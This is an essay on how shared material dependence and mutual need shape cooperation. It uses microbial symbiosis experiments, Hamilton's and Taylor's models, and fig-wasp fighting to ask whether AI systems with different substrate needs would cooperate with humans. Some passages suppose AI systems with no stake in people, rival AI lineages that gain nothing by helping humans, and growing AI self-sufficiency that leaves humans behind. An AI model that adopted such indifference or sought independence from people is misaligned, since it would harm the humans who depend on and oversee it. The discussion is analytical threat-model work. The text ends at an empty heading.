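# Shared material dependence and cooperation, and what happens when AI needs different things

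## Three kinds of dependence and why they might produce cooperation

People cannot live without air, water and food, and a shortage of any of these can affect a whole town at once. Many people think this shared vulnerability is part of why humans cooperate. AI systems have different substrate needs, meaning the physical conditions a system requires to keep existing. A language model runs on chips in a data centre, and the chips need electricity, cooling and eventually replacement. A famine would not directly affect such a system, so it may lack an incentive to cooperate that humans rely on in one another. Some writers go further and argue that meeting the machines' needs would eventually make Earth unlivable for people. Whether AI lacks this incentive depends largely on what "dependence" means, because the word covers several relations that do not always occur together.

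### Kennedy's air and Butler's machines

In his *American University Commencement Address*, Kennedy (1963) gave this intuition a well-known form. The US president asked his audience to rethink its attitude to the Soviet Union, and said the most basic link between the two peoples was that they inhabit one small planet, adding, "We all breathe the same air." Both sides need air and neither makes it, but this shared need is a weak explanation of cooperation, because Americans and Russians had breathed the same air all through the arms race that Kennedy wanted to halt. He put more weight on the fact that a total war would make both countries the primary targets and destroy within 24 hours everything they had built. He also did not count on fellow feeling. He said that even the most hostile nations will keep treaty obligations, but only those that serve their own interest.

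Almost exactly a century earlier, Samuel Butler made another argument in *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), a letter printed in a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He imagined machines improving until people were to them what horses and dogs are to people. He thought it reasonable to suppose that "the machines will treat us kindly", because they would need people to feed them, repair them, deliver their young and turn their dead into new machines. If mankind vanished, the machines would fare at least as badly as the British would if every animal on their island died and they had no foreign trade. Butler does not seem entirely serious (a footnote treats the knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe as a rudimentary organ), but his reasoning is clear. He added that machines would depend on people to reproduce only until they developed reproductive organs of their own. He observed that people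 were already helping them towards that, since machinery was already making machinery, and he ended the letter by calling for the destruction of every machine.

Kennedy's line is about parties who need the same thing, while Butler's conjecture is about parties who need different things and get them from each other. Kennedy's line doesn't apply to an AI system that does not breathe, but Butler's conjecture still may. Because AI runs on electricity and people run on food, they lack one possible reason to cooperate. They also lack one possible reason to fight, since AI systems don't need food, though they may well need the same water, land and power as people.

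### Common need, mutual dependence and shared fate

Two parties have a common need when both require the same outside thing. Neighbours who share a well all need its water, and if the well is full they have good reason to maintain the pump together. Two villages that share a well that is drying up also have a common need, but every bucket one village draws leaves less for the other. Whether a common need unites people or makes them rivals depends on how much of the resource there is and whether working together would produce more.

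Mutual dependence holds when each party needs something that the other supplies. A baker needs a miller's flour and the miller needs the baker to buy it, so neither wants the other to go out of business. They still have opposed interests in the price of flour, and either may threaten to walk away to get a better one. Syme and Balliet (2024) allow for such conflict in *Psychological Adaptations for Fitness Interdependence Underlie Cooperation Across Human Ecologies*. They divide fitness interdependence, evolutionary researchers' term for the effects that individuals have on one another's survival and reproduction, into four dimensions: how far interests agree, how much each party's results depend on the other's conduct, the balance of power, and coordination. When interests conflict, Syme and Balliet expect defection if the parties hardly need each other, and threats of defection as a bargaining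 tactic if they need each other badly.

Shared fate means that the parties gain and lose together, whatever the cause. Two sailors in a small boat share a fate in a storm. *Understanding cooperation through fitness interdependence* (Aktipis, Cronk and colleagues, 2018) compares the idea to a Ferris wheel. Two people in the same car rise and fall together, people in nearby cars mostly do, and people in opposite cars move in opposite directions. Someone on a different wheel moves independently of them.

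The wheel illustrates correlation, which can mislead. Two farmers at opposite ends of a valley may lose their crops in the same drought, but neither would gain by hauling water to the other's field. The sailors do gain from helping each other, because each needs the other fit to bail if he is to stay afloat. Aktipis and colleagues' formal definition excludes the farmers because it covers only the degree to which organisms influence each other's success in replicating their genes.

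### Hamilton's rule and Roberts's stake

What the farmer lacks is a stake, which is the amount one party gains or loses when another gains or loses one unit. Biologists first worked out the consequences of this for relatives. In 1964 W. D. Hamilton gave the condition under which natural selection favours costly help:

*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is how much survival and reproduction the helper loses, *b* is how much the recipient gains, and *r* is their relatedness. *Resolving selfish and spiteful interdependent conflict* (2024) defines relatedness as the chance that the two carry the same variant of a gene, over and above the chance for any two members of the population. For full siblings *r* is one half, and for first cousins it is one eighth. Nowak (2006) quotes the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's remark that he would jump into the river to save two brothers or eight cousins. In either case, their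 relatedness to him adds up to one, which just balances the loss of his own life.

In 2005 the biologist Gilbert Roberts put stake in the place of relatedness:

*sb* > *c*

*Cooperating to show that you care* (Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues, 2021), which Roberts co-wrote, presents his formula as a generalisation of Hamilton's rule to interests that are not genetic. The formula still covers relatives, but it also covers mates, long-standing exchange partners, and members of a group that becomes safer as it grows.

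Suppose that helping takes 2 units from the helper and gives the recipient 5. If the helper's stake in the recipient is 0.5, the helper gets back 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 units, for a net gain of 0.5. If the stake is 0.3, the helper gets back only 1.5 units, for a net loss of 0.5. The act and the recipient's gratitude are the same in both cases, and only the stake differs. The helper breaks even at a stake of 2/5, or 0.4.

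Stakes can also be negative. Aktipis (2015), in *Principles of cooperation across systems*, gives the case of competitors, who lose when their rivals gain. At a stake of −0.3, the helper in the example would lose the 2 and a further 1.5 because the rival is better off. The villages sharing the shrinking well are in roughly that position over water, although they may have a positive stake in each other when raiders come. Aktipis stresses that cooperation and conflict often coexist in the same system.

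One party can have a stake in another without the other having a stake in it. *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* (Barclay, 2025) gives the example of a tree that shades the animals beneath it. The animals would benefit from protecting the tree even though it cannot detect their help, but the tree need not have a stake in them. Similarly, people who come to rely on AI acquire a reason to keep it running, but this alone gives the AI no reason to look after people. Butler's conjecture requires machines to have a stake in humans.

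That stake also shrinks when a replacement is available. In Barclay's model, two partners exchange help over many rounds, and one will drop out unless the other gives something up to save it. If the partnership is worth 2 a round and should last another four rounds, saving the partner is worth any sacrifice smaller than 8. If there is a 90 per cent chance of finding an equally good substitute, the rescue is worth only a tenth as much, 0.8. So a machine might depend on human technicians as a group but have almost no stake in any particular one.

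Dependence of the kind Butler described could still leave people in a condition that few of them would choose. In experiments that Barclay ran with a colleague, people would pay anonymously to keep a cooperative partner in the game, but were not particularly willing to pay just to raise that partner's earnings. Butler made the comparison with how people treat livestock, which he thought was "on the whole, with great kindness". A farmer has a stake in the health of his sheep, but he also decides where they live, whether they breed and when they die.

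### Why a benefit to everyone does not reward its provider

Groups of more than two parties face a further difficulty with public goods, which benefit parties whether or not they contribute. Those who contribute can end up worse off than those who don't, even when everybody gains.

*Acknowledging selection at sub-organismal levels resolves controversy on pro-cooperation mechanisms* (Shou, 2015) gives a toy example. A cooperator leaves one offspring and helps every other member of its group leave one more, while a cheater leaves two and helps nobody. In a group with three of each, each cooperator is helped by the other two and leaves 3 offspring, and each cheater is helped by all three cooperators and leaves 5. Cooperators therefore fall from half the group to 9 of the 24 offspring, or 37.5 per cent, even though every member leaves more offspring than it would in a group of only cheaters,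 where each leaves 2. As Nowak observes, a population of only cooperators has the highest average fitness, yet selection in a well-mixed population drives cooperators to extinction.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) applies this difficulty to Butler, whom it quotes in its epigraph. Suppose that all AI systems rely on people for resources and repair, and that they belong to competing lineages, each a line of systems that share the same trained weights and infrastructure. If one lineage spends some of its resources on helping people, the people flourish and can support more machines of every kind, including those of rival lineages that contributed nothing. Butler's argument skips this problem by treating "the machines" as a single party. Machines as a whole could have a large stake in humanity even if no lineage gained a competitive advantage by helping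 people.

Biologists know of two broad remedies. One is partner choice, in which individuals direct their help to those who have helped them. The other is partner fidelity feedback, in which partners stay together so long that a cheater suffers when its neglected partner declines. Both give most of the returns to those who helped.

With Shou's numbers, uneven grouping can also raise the cooperators' share. If six cooperators and six cheaters are split into two evenly mixed groups, the cooperators fall from 50 to 37.5 per cent, as above. Suppose instead that one group has five cooperators and one cheater, and the other has one cooperator and five cheaters. Inside each group the cheaters still leave more offspring per head (7 against 5 in the first, 3 against 1 in the second). But the first group grows to 32 and the second only to 16, so cooperators rise to 26 out of 48, about 54 per cent.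 Cooperation can spread in this case because the members of each group share a fate that differs from the other group's.

### Incentive and disposition

So far we have discussed incentives, that is, whether helping benefits the helper. A cooperative disposition is a lasting tendency to help, which may persist after the benefit ends. We cannot tell from theories of selection alone which of the two explains a helpful act. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* explains, biologists classify an act as altruistic by its consequences for reproduction, regardless of intention, so they can apply the word to insects. As long as helping is beneficial, a partner who helps only for the benefit looks the same as one who would help anyway. Kennedy's hostile nations, which keep a treaty only while it suits them, cooperate from incentive alone.

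In people, depending on someone and caring about them are loosely connected. Barclay and colleagues expect that someone whose fortunes depend on another will come to feel warmth and concern for that person, and that these feelings will track the real stake imperfectly. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes reciprocity as each partner making cooperation conditional on what the other did before. Reciprocity that starts this way can develop, as Barclay notes, into deep concern for a friend, and friends stop keeping count. The baker may still drive the old miller to hospital long after retiring. Aktipis and colleagues warn that people can also misjudge how far their fates are joined, and that extreme rituals or manipulative talk of brotherhood may mislead them into sacrificing themselves for others.

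A person can keep a disposition for life after the incentive for it has gone. In a population under selection, a tendency that disadvantages its bearers and brings no offsetting benefit should become rarer over the generations, at a rate that depends on the size of the disadvantage. AI systems complicate this because developers retrain and replace them, and a disposition in one model may not pass to its successor.

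Butler's letter raises the two questions that any evidence on this subject has to answer: whether dependence produces cooperation, and what happens when the dependence ends. The most useful cases are those in which dependence weakened or someone removed it, because when two parties have always needed each other and always got along, nobody can tell whether the need was the cause. For AI, weaker dependence would mean greater self-sufficiency, the degree to which AI systems could power, repair and reproduce themselves without human help. Lo and Zhao warn that helpful behaviour may arise, and may even last, in an amount too small to keep people alive.

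## Microbes whose survival is tied to their host, and what they do when it is not

Biologists can use microbes to test how shared dependence affects cooperation, whereas nobody can rerun the arms race without the shared air. In a laboratory, they can tie the survival of two organisms together or separate it, wait some weeks or months, and measure how much one helps or harms the other. Microbes have no affection or foresight, so any cooperation that evolves in these experiments comes from selection.

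### Two routes from host to host

A symbiont is an organism that lives in or on another organism, its host. Symbionts can be helpful or parasitic. In vertical transmission, a symbiont passes from a host to that host's offspring, as when bacteria inside a female insect enter her eggs. In horizontal transmission, it spreads to unrelated hosts through contact or the surrounding water or soil. Many symbionts spread both vertically and horizontally.

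A purely vertical symbiont, which passes only from a host to its offspring, leaves descendants only if its host does. Suppose a mild strain lets its host raise ten infected offspring and also spreads to two unrelated hosts. A harsher strain takes more from its host, which raises only six infected offspring, but it spreads to nine unrelated hosts. The harsher strain reaches 15 new hosts and the mild one 12, so the harsher one becomes more common. If neither strain can spread to unrelated hosts, the harsher one reaches only six new hosts and the mild one ten, so the mild one becomes more common. Both strains need a living host in either case, and each lost offspring means one fewer new host, but a symbiont can make up for that loss only if it can spread to unrelated hosts.

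*Transmission, relatedness, and the evolution of cooperative symbionts* (Leeks, dos Santos and West, 2019) describes two ways biologists have explained the effect of vertical transmission. One is the alignment of interests in the example above, and the other is relatedness among the symbionts. A bacterium that uses energy to make a vitamin for its host helps every other bacterium living there, so the vitamin is a public good among them. Inherited symbionts tend to be close kin, and by Hamilton's rule, selection can favor helping kin even when the helper reproduces less as a result. Symbionts from the environment often belong to several competing lineages, so a lineage that takes less from the host leaves more for its rivals.

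Hosts may create this kinship among symbionts. In the model from *Microbial warfare and the evolution of symbiosis* (2022), unrelated strains waste resources on toxins against each other, so selection favours hosts that limit the mix of strains they carry or pass on. This control can become so tight that transmission is effectively vertical. If cooperation depends mostly on kinship among symbionts, needing the same host will not be enough to make rival lineages cooperate. Lo and Zhao raise the same problem about competing lineages of AI systems.

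### Experiments that changed the route

In *Selection of Benevolence in a Host-Parasite System* (1991), James Bull, Ian Molineux and William Rice tested how the way a virus spreads affects the harm it does to its host. They used a filamentous phage, a thread-shaped virus that infects the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* and multiplies without killing the cell. When an infected cell divides, its daughters inherit the virus. The viruses carried a gene for antibiotic resistance, so only infected bacteria survived in a medium containing the antibiotic. With no uninfected bacteria left to invade, the virus could increase only as fast as its hosts did, and the variants that slowed bacterial growth least took over. When the virus could also infect new bacteria, the mild variants lost this advantage. In a 2005 account of this line of work, the science writer Carl Zimmer reports that viruses became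 much milder within a few dozen generations when conditions favoured vertical transmission, from parent cell to daughter.

Sachs and Wilcox (2005), in *A shift to parasitism in the jellyfish symbiont Symbiodinium microadriaticum*, did the same with an animal host. The upside-down jellyfish houses algae that feed it by photosynthesis, which it acquires mostly from seawater. Sachs and Wilcox passed algae only from parent to offspring in one treatment and made them spread infectiously between hosts in the other. The infectious algae came to multiply faster inside the jellyfish and leave it at higher rates, and their hosts grew and reproduced less. Because the treatments differed in the route of transmission, the experiment is good evidence that the route caused the difference.

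It also leaves unexplained why algae in the sea are mostly helpful even though they already spread infectiously. The project's grant abstract on Grantome, a database of research funding, gives two possible explanations, partner fidelity or partner choice by hosts that also penalise cheaters. Sachs and Wilcox found a trade-off between the harm that algae did to their hosts and the algae's own fitness, which may also stop infectious algae from becoming ever more harmful.

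Bacteria that live inside amoebae changed in the same direction as the jellyfish algae. *Molecular causes of an evolutionary shift along the parasitism–mutualism continuum* (Herrera, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) found that the bacteria became more infective and more harmful when they had to reach a new host to survive. The paper traced the change to mutations and a marked switch in which genes were active.

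An experiment with M13, another filamentous phage of *E. coli*, went against the simple prediction. Shapiro, Williams and Turner (2016), in *Evolution of parasitism and mutualism between filamentous phage M13 and Escherichia coli*, first found that M13 helped its host in the small wells of their culture plates, where infected bacteria grew faster and denser than uninfected ones. They then kept 18 populations in each of four treatments for 20 rounds of growth and dilution. One treatment received no fresh bacteria. In two others, fresh uninfected bacteria made up about 1 per cent or about 50 per cent of the population at the start of each round. In the fourth, they discarded the old bacteria each round and transferred only the virus.

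Virus from the fourth treatment showed no sign of having turned harmful, although the standard view predicts that it should have. The treatment with 1 per cent fresh bacteria was the only one in which the evolved infected bacteria grew significantly faster than their infected ancestors. Shapiro and colleagues connect this to newer theory, in which a little horizontal transmission can speed up the evolution of helpfulness if the same trait both benefits the host and helps the symbiont spread. They did not identify such a trait, and they could not rid the evolved bacteria of the virus to see how well the bacteria grew without it. The mosquito parasite in *Mutualism in disguise* (2026) also spreads both vertically and horizontally, and it promotes egg production in its host.

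By the end, 15 of the 18 populations that received no fresh bacteria had stopped yielding any virus, even though the virus had started out helpful and this treatment came closest to pure vertical transmission. Shapiro and colleagues think the most likely reason is chance. A newly infected cell holds about 30 to 50 copies of the viral DNA, but cells that inherit the infection hold only 5 to 15, and no mechanism ensures that each daughter cell receives one. In their simulations, a helpful virus could die out even when more than 90 per cent of daughter cells retained it. If one daughter cell in ten received no virus, and infection did not affect growth, only about 12 per cent of cells would still carry the virus after 20 divisions. Without fresh bacteria to infect, the virus had little chance to make up such losses.

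Virus from the three treatments in which both partners could evolve also harmed the original strain of bacteria, which grew less well with it than with no virus. But the bacteria that had evolved alongside this virus grew well. The virus had adapted to that particular partner rather than becoming harmless in general.

### Making rivals depend on each other

Joel Sachs, who ran the jellyfish experiment, also did the reverse with Bull, creating a dependence where none had existed. Zimmer describes how they took two viruses of *E. coli*, f1 and IKe, that each make fewer copies when they share a cell, because both use the same cell machinery and the proteins of one can seize the DNA of the other by mistake. Sachs and Bull gave each virus a gene for resistance to a different antibiotic. They let the viruses infect bacteria for 16 minutes, then added both drugs, which killed every cell that did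 not contain both viruses. After an hour they collected the new viruses and started again with fresh bacteria.

After 50 rounds, f1 produced 50 times as many copies of itself as at the start, and IKe produced 1,000 times as many. Many particles now contained both genomes in a single coat, so the two viruses entered new cells together. The change took eight mutations in f1 and nine in IKe.

The two viruses competed from the beginning because both needed the same cell machinery. The antibiotics also made them depend on each other, since neither could now survive without the other's resistance gene. Because Sachs and Bull created this dependence themselves, its effect is clearer here than in any natural partnership. The result was lopsided, however, because after about 20 rounds IKe could no longer make its own coat and had to use f1's.

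A change in wild fruit flies fits the same theory. *Wolbachia* is a bacterium that lives inside insect cells and passes from mothers to offspring through the egg. In the 1980s a strain of it was spreading through fruit flies in California, although infected females laid 15 to 20 per cent fewer eggs in laboratory tests. It could spread because many eggs fail to hatch when an uninfected female mates with an infected male, which puts uninfected females at a disadvantage. Some 20 years later, Andrew Weeks and colleagues found that infected females in the laboratory laid on average about 10 per cent more eggs than uninfected ones (*From Parasite to Mutualist*, 2007). They attribute the reversal to changes in the bacterium, and their data suggest a smaller shift of the same kind in the wild.

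California had no comparison population in which *Wolbachia* spread infectiously, so this evidence is weaker than a controlled experiment. It does show that the shared interest covers only some hosts. *Wolbachia* came to help infected females, which pass it to their offspring. Infected males do not pass it on, and their sperm still destroys the eggs of uninfected females.

### What happens to hosts that lose their symbionts

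Fisher, Henry and colleagues (2017), in *The evolution of host-symbiont dependence*, studied how much hosts depend on helpful bacteria. They collected published experiments in which researchers had removed the bacteria and measured the host's survival, growth or reproduction, and they treated a larger decline as greater dependence. Their data cover 106 partnerships between 58 kinds of bacteria and 89 host species, including insects, plants, fungi and worms.

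| Bacteria removed | Average loss of host fitness |
|---|---|
| Vertically transmitted | 52% |
| Horizontally transmitted | 21% |
| Providing nutrients | 43% |
| Providing defence | 28% |
| Vertically transmitted, providing nutrients | 61% |
| Horizontally transmitted, providing nutrients | 19% |

Hosts depended most on bacteria that they inherited and that fed them. Fisher and colleagues had expected the kind of service to matter, because a host uses vitamins and amino acids in every generation but needs protection from a parasite only where the parasite is present. They advise caution in comparing feeding with protection, since the measured benefit of a protective bacterium depends on which enemies the experiment includes. The pattern has exceptions. The giant deep-sea tubeworm picks up its bacteria from the water in each generation and cannot live without them. Aphids reliably inherit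 a defensive bacterium called *Regiella insecticola* but suffer no appreciable loss when researchers remove it.

Because related species resemble one another, a few well-studied families of insects could create a pattern by themselves. When Fisher and colleagues allowed for shared ancestry, the estimated gap between the two routes was still 37 to 39 percentage points, but the intervals around these estimates were wide and extended a little past zero. When they used only fecundity, the measure they trust most, and allowed for the hosts' ancestry, the interval excluded zero.

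Fisher and colleagues say that such comparisons do not demonstrate causation. Inheritance may lead to dependence, because a host lineage that always has the same bacteria can lose abilities that the bacteria supply. Dependence may also lead to inheritance, because a host that can't live without a bacterium benefits from passing it to its young. A third factor, such as a poor diet, might encourage both. The age of a partnership does not appear to be such a factor, because it was not associated with dependence among the 54 partnerships of known age.

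Biologists can sometimes establish which of two changes came first by reconstructing the ancestors of living species. West, Dewar and colleagues give an example from birds in *The evolutionary and ecological consequences of cooperation*. Species that breed cooperatively are more common in harsh climates, and the reconstruction suggested that cooperation came first, although researchers had usually supposed that hardship led to it. Cooperative lineages moved into harsh environments at twice the rate of other lineages, while lineages already in harsh environments were no more likely to become cooperative. Dependence may also follow from cooperation. West and colleagues note that bacterial partners allowed insects to take up diets low in B vitamins, such as blood and plant sap. An insect on such a diet needs a partner to supply the missing vitamins.

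Losing a symbiont can badly harm a host even if the host was no better off for acquiring it. The review *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* (2019) recounts Kwang Jeon's experiment on amoebae that had accidentally picked up a bacterial infection. At first the infected amoebae were smaller, grew more slowly and tolerated starvation less well, and the infection killed some of them. After five years in culture they grew normally, with just as many bacteria inside them. Jeon exchanged nuclei between evolved and ancestral amoebae and showed that the hosts themselves had changed and had come to need the bacteria. Removing the infection would now do them great harm, although their ancestors had lived well without it.

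Symbionts can depend on their hosts without helping them. *Mutualism in disguise* describes the ancestors of the Apicomplexa, the group that includes the malaria parasite, as free-living organisms that made their own food from sunlight. Their descendants lost the genes for this and came to depend heavily on the animals they infect as parasites. Fisher and colleagues included only bacteria with a reported benefit to the host, so their data can't show how often dependence leads to parasitism rather than cooperation.

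### How partnerships end

*Pathways to Mutualism Breakdown* (Joel Sachs and Ellen Simms, 2006) describes three ways in which a mutualism, a relationship between species from which both benefit, can end: one partner becomes a parasite, one partner abandons the other and lives independently, or the partners die out. Sachs and Simms looked at evolutionary family trees for parasites and independent species that descend from mutualists. They found that returns to independence had occurred in many different groups, and that shifts to parasitism, which theorists had worried about most, were relatively rare.

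Family trees of living species are likely to miss partnerships that ended in extinction. A single partnership may also fail in more than one way. *Exploring mechanisms that affect coral cooperation* (2018) cites work suggesting that when corals and their algae separate under environmental stress, the algae may first have turned parasitic. Still, the trees suggest a different danger from the one in the jellyfish experiment. A partner that no longer needs another may stop supplying it. That can be just as serious for the one left behind if it can no longer survive alone.

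The most extreme known case of a host discarding its symbiont involves mitochondria, which also figure in arguments about AI. Mitochondria are the compartments in which most complex cells use oxygen to release energy, and they descend from free-living bacteria. Fisher and colleagues note that these bacteria became integrated into other cells and passed only from parent to offspring. Over more than a billion years, they lost most of their genes or transferred them to the host's nucleus. Cells that live without oxygen often have much reduced mitochondria, but even these usually help to make iron–sulphur clusters, small chemical units that many essential proteins contain. Biologists had long thought that no complex cell could lose its mitochondria altogether.

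Anna Karnkowska and colleagues reported an exception in *A Eukaryote without a Mitochondrial Organelle* (2016). They sequenced the genome of *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism from the gut of a chinchilla, and found no trace of a mitochondrion. The gut contains little oxygen, and *Monocercomonoides* gets its energy by breaking down nutrients in the main body of the cell. It makes iron–sulphur clusters using a different set of genes, which its ancestors acquired from bacteria. Karnkowska and colleagues infer that this substitute made the mitochondrion dispensable.

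Even after a billion years of reproducing together, a cell could lose its mitochondria once it had another source for everything they supplied. Such losses are very rare because the cell needed so many substitutes at once. By then, however, the mitochondria were hardly separate from the cell. They had few genes or interests of their own, and losing them was more like a cave fish losing its eyes than one partner leaving another.

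### Exchange between partners with different needs

Legumes and the soil bacteria called rhizobia are partners that need different things. Legumes, such as soybeans, make sugar from sunlight but can't use the nitrogen in the air. Rhizobia can convert that nitrogen into a form that plants use, but they need sugar to do it. The plant houses the bacteria in small swellings on its roots, called nodules, and gives them sugar in exchange for the converted nitrogen. Butler imagined a similar relation between people and machines.

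Legumes acquire rhizobia from the soil in each generation, so the bacteria's reproduction is not tied to the plant's. Fixing nitrogen takes a lot of energy, and one plant usually houses several strains. A strain could therefore take the plant's sugar and fix no nitrogen, relying on its competitors to supply the plant. If the reasoning behind the jellyfish experiment applies here, such cheats should spread.

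In *Host Sanctions and the Legume–Rhizobium Mutualism* (2003), Toby Kiers and colleagues tested whether host sanctions could be one reason cheating bacteria do not take over. A sanction here is any response by a host that lowers the success of a partner that delivers too little, and it requires no judgement or intention. They used a normally cooperative strain rather than natural cheats, and stopped it from cooperating by replacing the air around the nodules with a mixture of argon and oxygen, which left the bacteria almost no nitrogen to fix. Because they used the same strain in both conditions, inherited differences between cheats and cooperators could not explain the result.

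The comparison covered whole plants, the two halves of a single root system, and individual nodules. The smaller scales matter because a plant without nitrogen grows poorly and might feed all its bacteria less. Both halves of a root system belong to the same plant, so when only one half is in ordinary air, a difference between them means that the plant is treating its nodules differently. At all three scales, the bacteria that fixed no nitrogen reproduced only about half as well as those that did. The plants seemed to reduce the oxygen supply to unproductive nodules, which may be how the sanction works.

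Partner choice has a similar effect. A host can admit some symbionts and exclude others, or direct more resources to those that supply more. Both mechanisms work only if the host responds to what each partner delivers and controls something the partner needs. Nodule walls help with the first condition by keeping groups of bacteria apart, though a cheat that shares a nodule with productive bacteria may escape the penalty. The host meets the second condition by controlling the bacteria's supply of oxygen and sugar.

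Dependence can still vary a great deal within one such exchange. The single-celled *Paramecium bursaria* carries green algae that feed it by photosynthesis. In *Variation and asymmetry in host-symbiont dependence in a microbial symbiosis*, Minter, Lowe and colleagues (2018) paired hosts and algae in different combinations. In some pairings each partner could do without the other, while in others both had become dependent. Legumes can adjust their dependence within a single lifetime. As Fisher and colleagues note, legumes enter the partnership only in certain environments, and farmers who add nitrogen fertiliser commonly find fewer root nodules. A plant that can take its nitrogen from the soil houses fewer bacteria, however well those bacteria would have performed.

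## Fig wasps, bacteria and students: when needing the same thing causes conflict

A legume and its bacteria each supply something the other lacks, whereas two legumes growing side by side need the same light, water and soil. In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin wrote that the struggle for existence is almost always most severe between members of the same species, because they live in the same places, need the same food and face the same dangers. Yet people cite much the same facts to explain why humans cooperate.

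Ecologists later extended the point to different species. According to the principle of competitive exclusion, two species cannot live together indefinitely if the same scarce resource limits both in the same way, because the one that uses it slightly better will crowd out the other. In the 1930s the Russian biologist Georgy Gause grew two species of *Paramecium* together on the same food, and one died out. But *Paramecium bursaria* could share a tube with a competitor because it fed mostly on yeast at the bottom, while the other species fed on bacteria floating above.

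Needing the same things can cause conflict even between relatives, although Hamilton's rule gives them a reason to help each other. Hamilton thought that altruism would spread easily where animals stay close to their birthplace, because their neighbours would be kin. But those neighbours and their young also need the same food and nesting sites.

### Taylor's cancellation

Suppose four sisters with ten daughters each live on a patch of ground that has room for four breeding females. The 40 daughters compete for four places, so each sister can expect one of her daughters to breed. Now one sister gives up a daughter so that each of the others can raise one more. There are now 42 daughters but still only four places. The helper's nine daughters can expect 0.86 of a place between them, and each other sister's eleven can expect 1.05. The helper has lost 0.14 of a place, and her three sisters have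 gained the same amount in total. With a relatedness of one half, their gain makes up for only half of her loss.

If the daughters scatter over thousands of patches before they compete, two extra daughters barely change anyone's chances. Each daughter still has a 1 in 10 chance of a place, so the helper loses 0.1 of a place and her sisters gain 0.3. At a relatedness of one half, their gain is worth 0.15 to her, more than the 0.1 she loses, so selection favours helping.

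In most populations some young stay and others leave. Taylor (1992), in *Altruism in viscous populations*, worked out what happens in between. His model has *N* breeding females on each patch. Helping costs the helper *c* offspring and adds *b* offspring to the patch as a whole, including the helper's own share, *b*/*N*. A fraction *s* of the young stay to compete for the *N* places at home, and the rest move to distant patches where they have no relatives. *R* is a mother's average relatedness to the young born on her patch, her own included. In the simplest version, where the females reproduce asexually, the effect of helping on the helper's genes is:

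*W* = −*c* + *bR* − *s*²(*b* − *c*)*R*

The first two terms are Hamilton's rule. The third subtracts the effect on relatives who are displaced. Helping adds *b* − *c* young. A fraction *s* of them stay on the patch, and each displaces another individual. A fraction *s* of those displaced were born on the patch, and their average relatedness to the helper is *R*.

If four females share a patch and two-thirds of the young stay there, *R* is 3/8. Suppose helping means 1 fewer offspring for the helper and 3 more for those it helps. Hamilton's rule alone would favour helping, because 3 × 3/8 = 1.125, slightly more than the 1 offspring lost. But helping also displaces relatives, a loss equivalent to a third of an offspring for the helper, so the net effect is about −0.21 and selection opposes helping.

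*R* itself depends on how many young stay. Two young born on the same patch have the same mother with probability 1/*N*. Otherwise they are related only if both their mothers were born there:

*R* = 1/*N* + ((*N* − 1)/*N*)*s*²*R*

When Taylor put this into the first equation, the condition for helping to spread became simply:

*b*/*N* > *c*

Neither *s* nor *R* appears in this condition. Selection favours helping only if the helper's own share of the benefit exceeds what she loses by helping, just as among strangers. When more of the young stay at home, neighbours become closer kin but also compete harder with each other, and the two effects cancel exactly. Taylor found the same condition for species that reproduce sexually, including those like wasps, in which males hatch from unfertilised eggs.

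*Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (1994) shows that Hamilton's rule still gives the right answer in this case if biologists measure relatedness relative to the local competitors. If four sisters and their families compete only with one another, no sister is a closer relative than the average rival, so their relatedness is zero by this measure.

The exact cancellation depends on when the help comes. Taylor found that selection can favour real sacrifice among the young just before they disperse, because the extra survivors then compete with strangers. *Kin Selection in the RNA World* applies similar reasoning to self-copying molecules. Related molecules that stay close together compete for the same building blocks and binding sites on a surface. But if they speed up each other's copying and then disperse inside a small bubble of membrane, the extra copies displace unrelated molecules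 elsewhere.

It also depends on the number of breeding places being fixed. In a second paper from the same year, Taylor (1992) traced the difficulty to Hamilton, who noted in 1964 that altruism would spread more slowly if every group received a standard allotment of reproductive potential, an observation he credited to a 1924 paper by Haldane. Hamilton also wrote that conditions are hostile to altruism when thriving areas can't expand. If the four sisters could clear ground for a fifth breeding place, the helper's loss would no longer have to equal her sisters' gain.

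### The scale of competition

Biologists call competition local when individuals compete with the same ones they might help, and global when they compete with the population at large. The theorist Steven Frank added this to Hamilton's rule with a number *a*, the proportion of competition that is local:

*r*[*B* − *a*(*B* − *c*)] > *c*

Here *B* is the benefit the recipient would get if it did not compete with the helper's other neighbours. In the earlier example, helping has a cost of 2, *B* is 5 and relatedness is 0.5. If all competition is global, the helper gets back 2.5, which is more than the cost. If a third of it is local, she gets back exactly 2 and breaks even. If all of it is local, she gets back only 1, however large *B* is.

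Male fig wasps are close to this last case. In many species the males are wingless and never leave the fig where they develop. They mate there with winged females, who then fly away. Some males have armoured bodies and huge mandibles, and bite off one another's legs and heads. In *Cooperation and Competition between Relatives*, West, Pen and Griffin treat these fights as an extreme case in which competition between relatives cancels the advantage of altruism towards them.

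Hamilton had expected less fighting in species whose competing males were more closely related. If competition is entirely local, kinship should make no difference, and males should fight most where there are few females. In 2001 biologists tested these predictions on 25 wasp species from Malaysian figs. They collected nearly ripe figs, let the wasps emerge into jars, and scored each male's injuries from 0 to 8, with half a point for a lost antenna and 8 for a lost head. They estimated how closely the males were related from the sex ratio, because when fewer mothers lay eggs in a fig, the males are more closely related and females make up a larger share of the brood.

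Across species, the average number of females in a fig ranged from about 2 to 575, and the share of males with the most severe injuries ranged from under 1 per cent to 48 per cent. After the team allowed for shared ancestry, relatedness accounted for only 6 per cent of the variation in average injury, which could easily be chance. The number of females accounted for 28 per cent, and males fought less where females were plentiful.

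This evidence is moderately strong. The 25 species yielded only 16 independent comparisons and the estimates of relatedness were indirect, so the test could have missed a weak effect of kinship. The link between severe injuries alone and the number of females was statistically significant only when the team excluded comparisons among the pollinating species, none of which fight. In some fighting species, males can also move to other figs, which makes their competition less local. Still, the males all needed mates from the same fig, and the danger depended on how many females were there, much as the two villages' conflict depended on the water in their well.

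### Bacteria that share an iron scavenger

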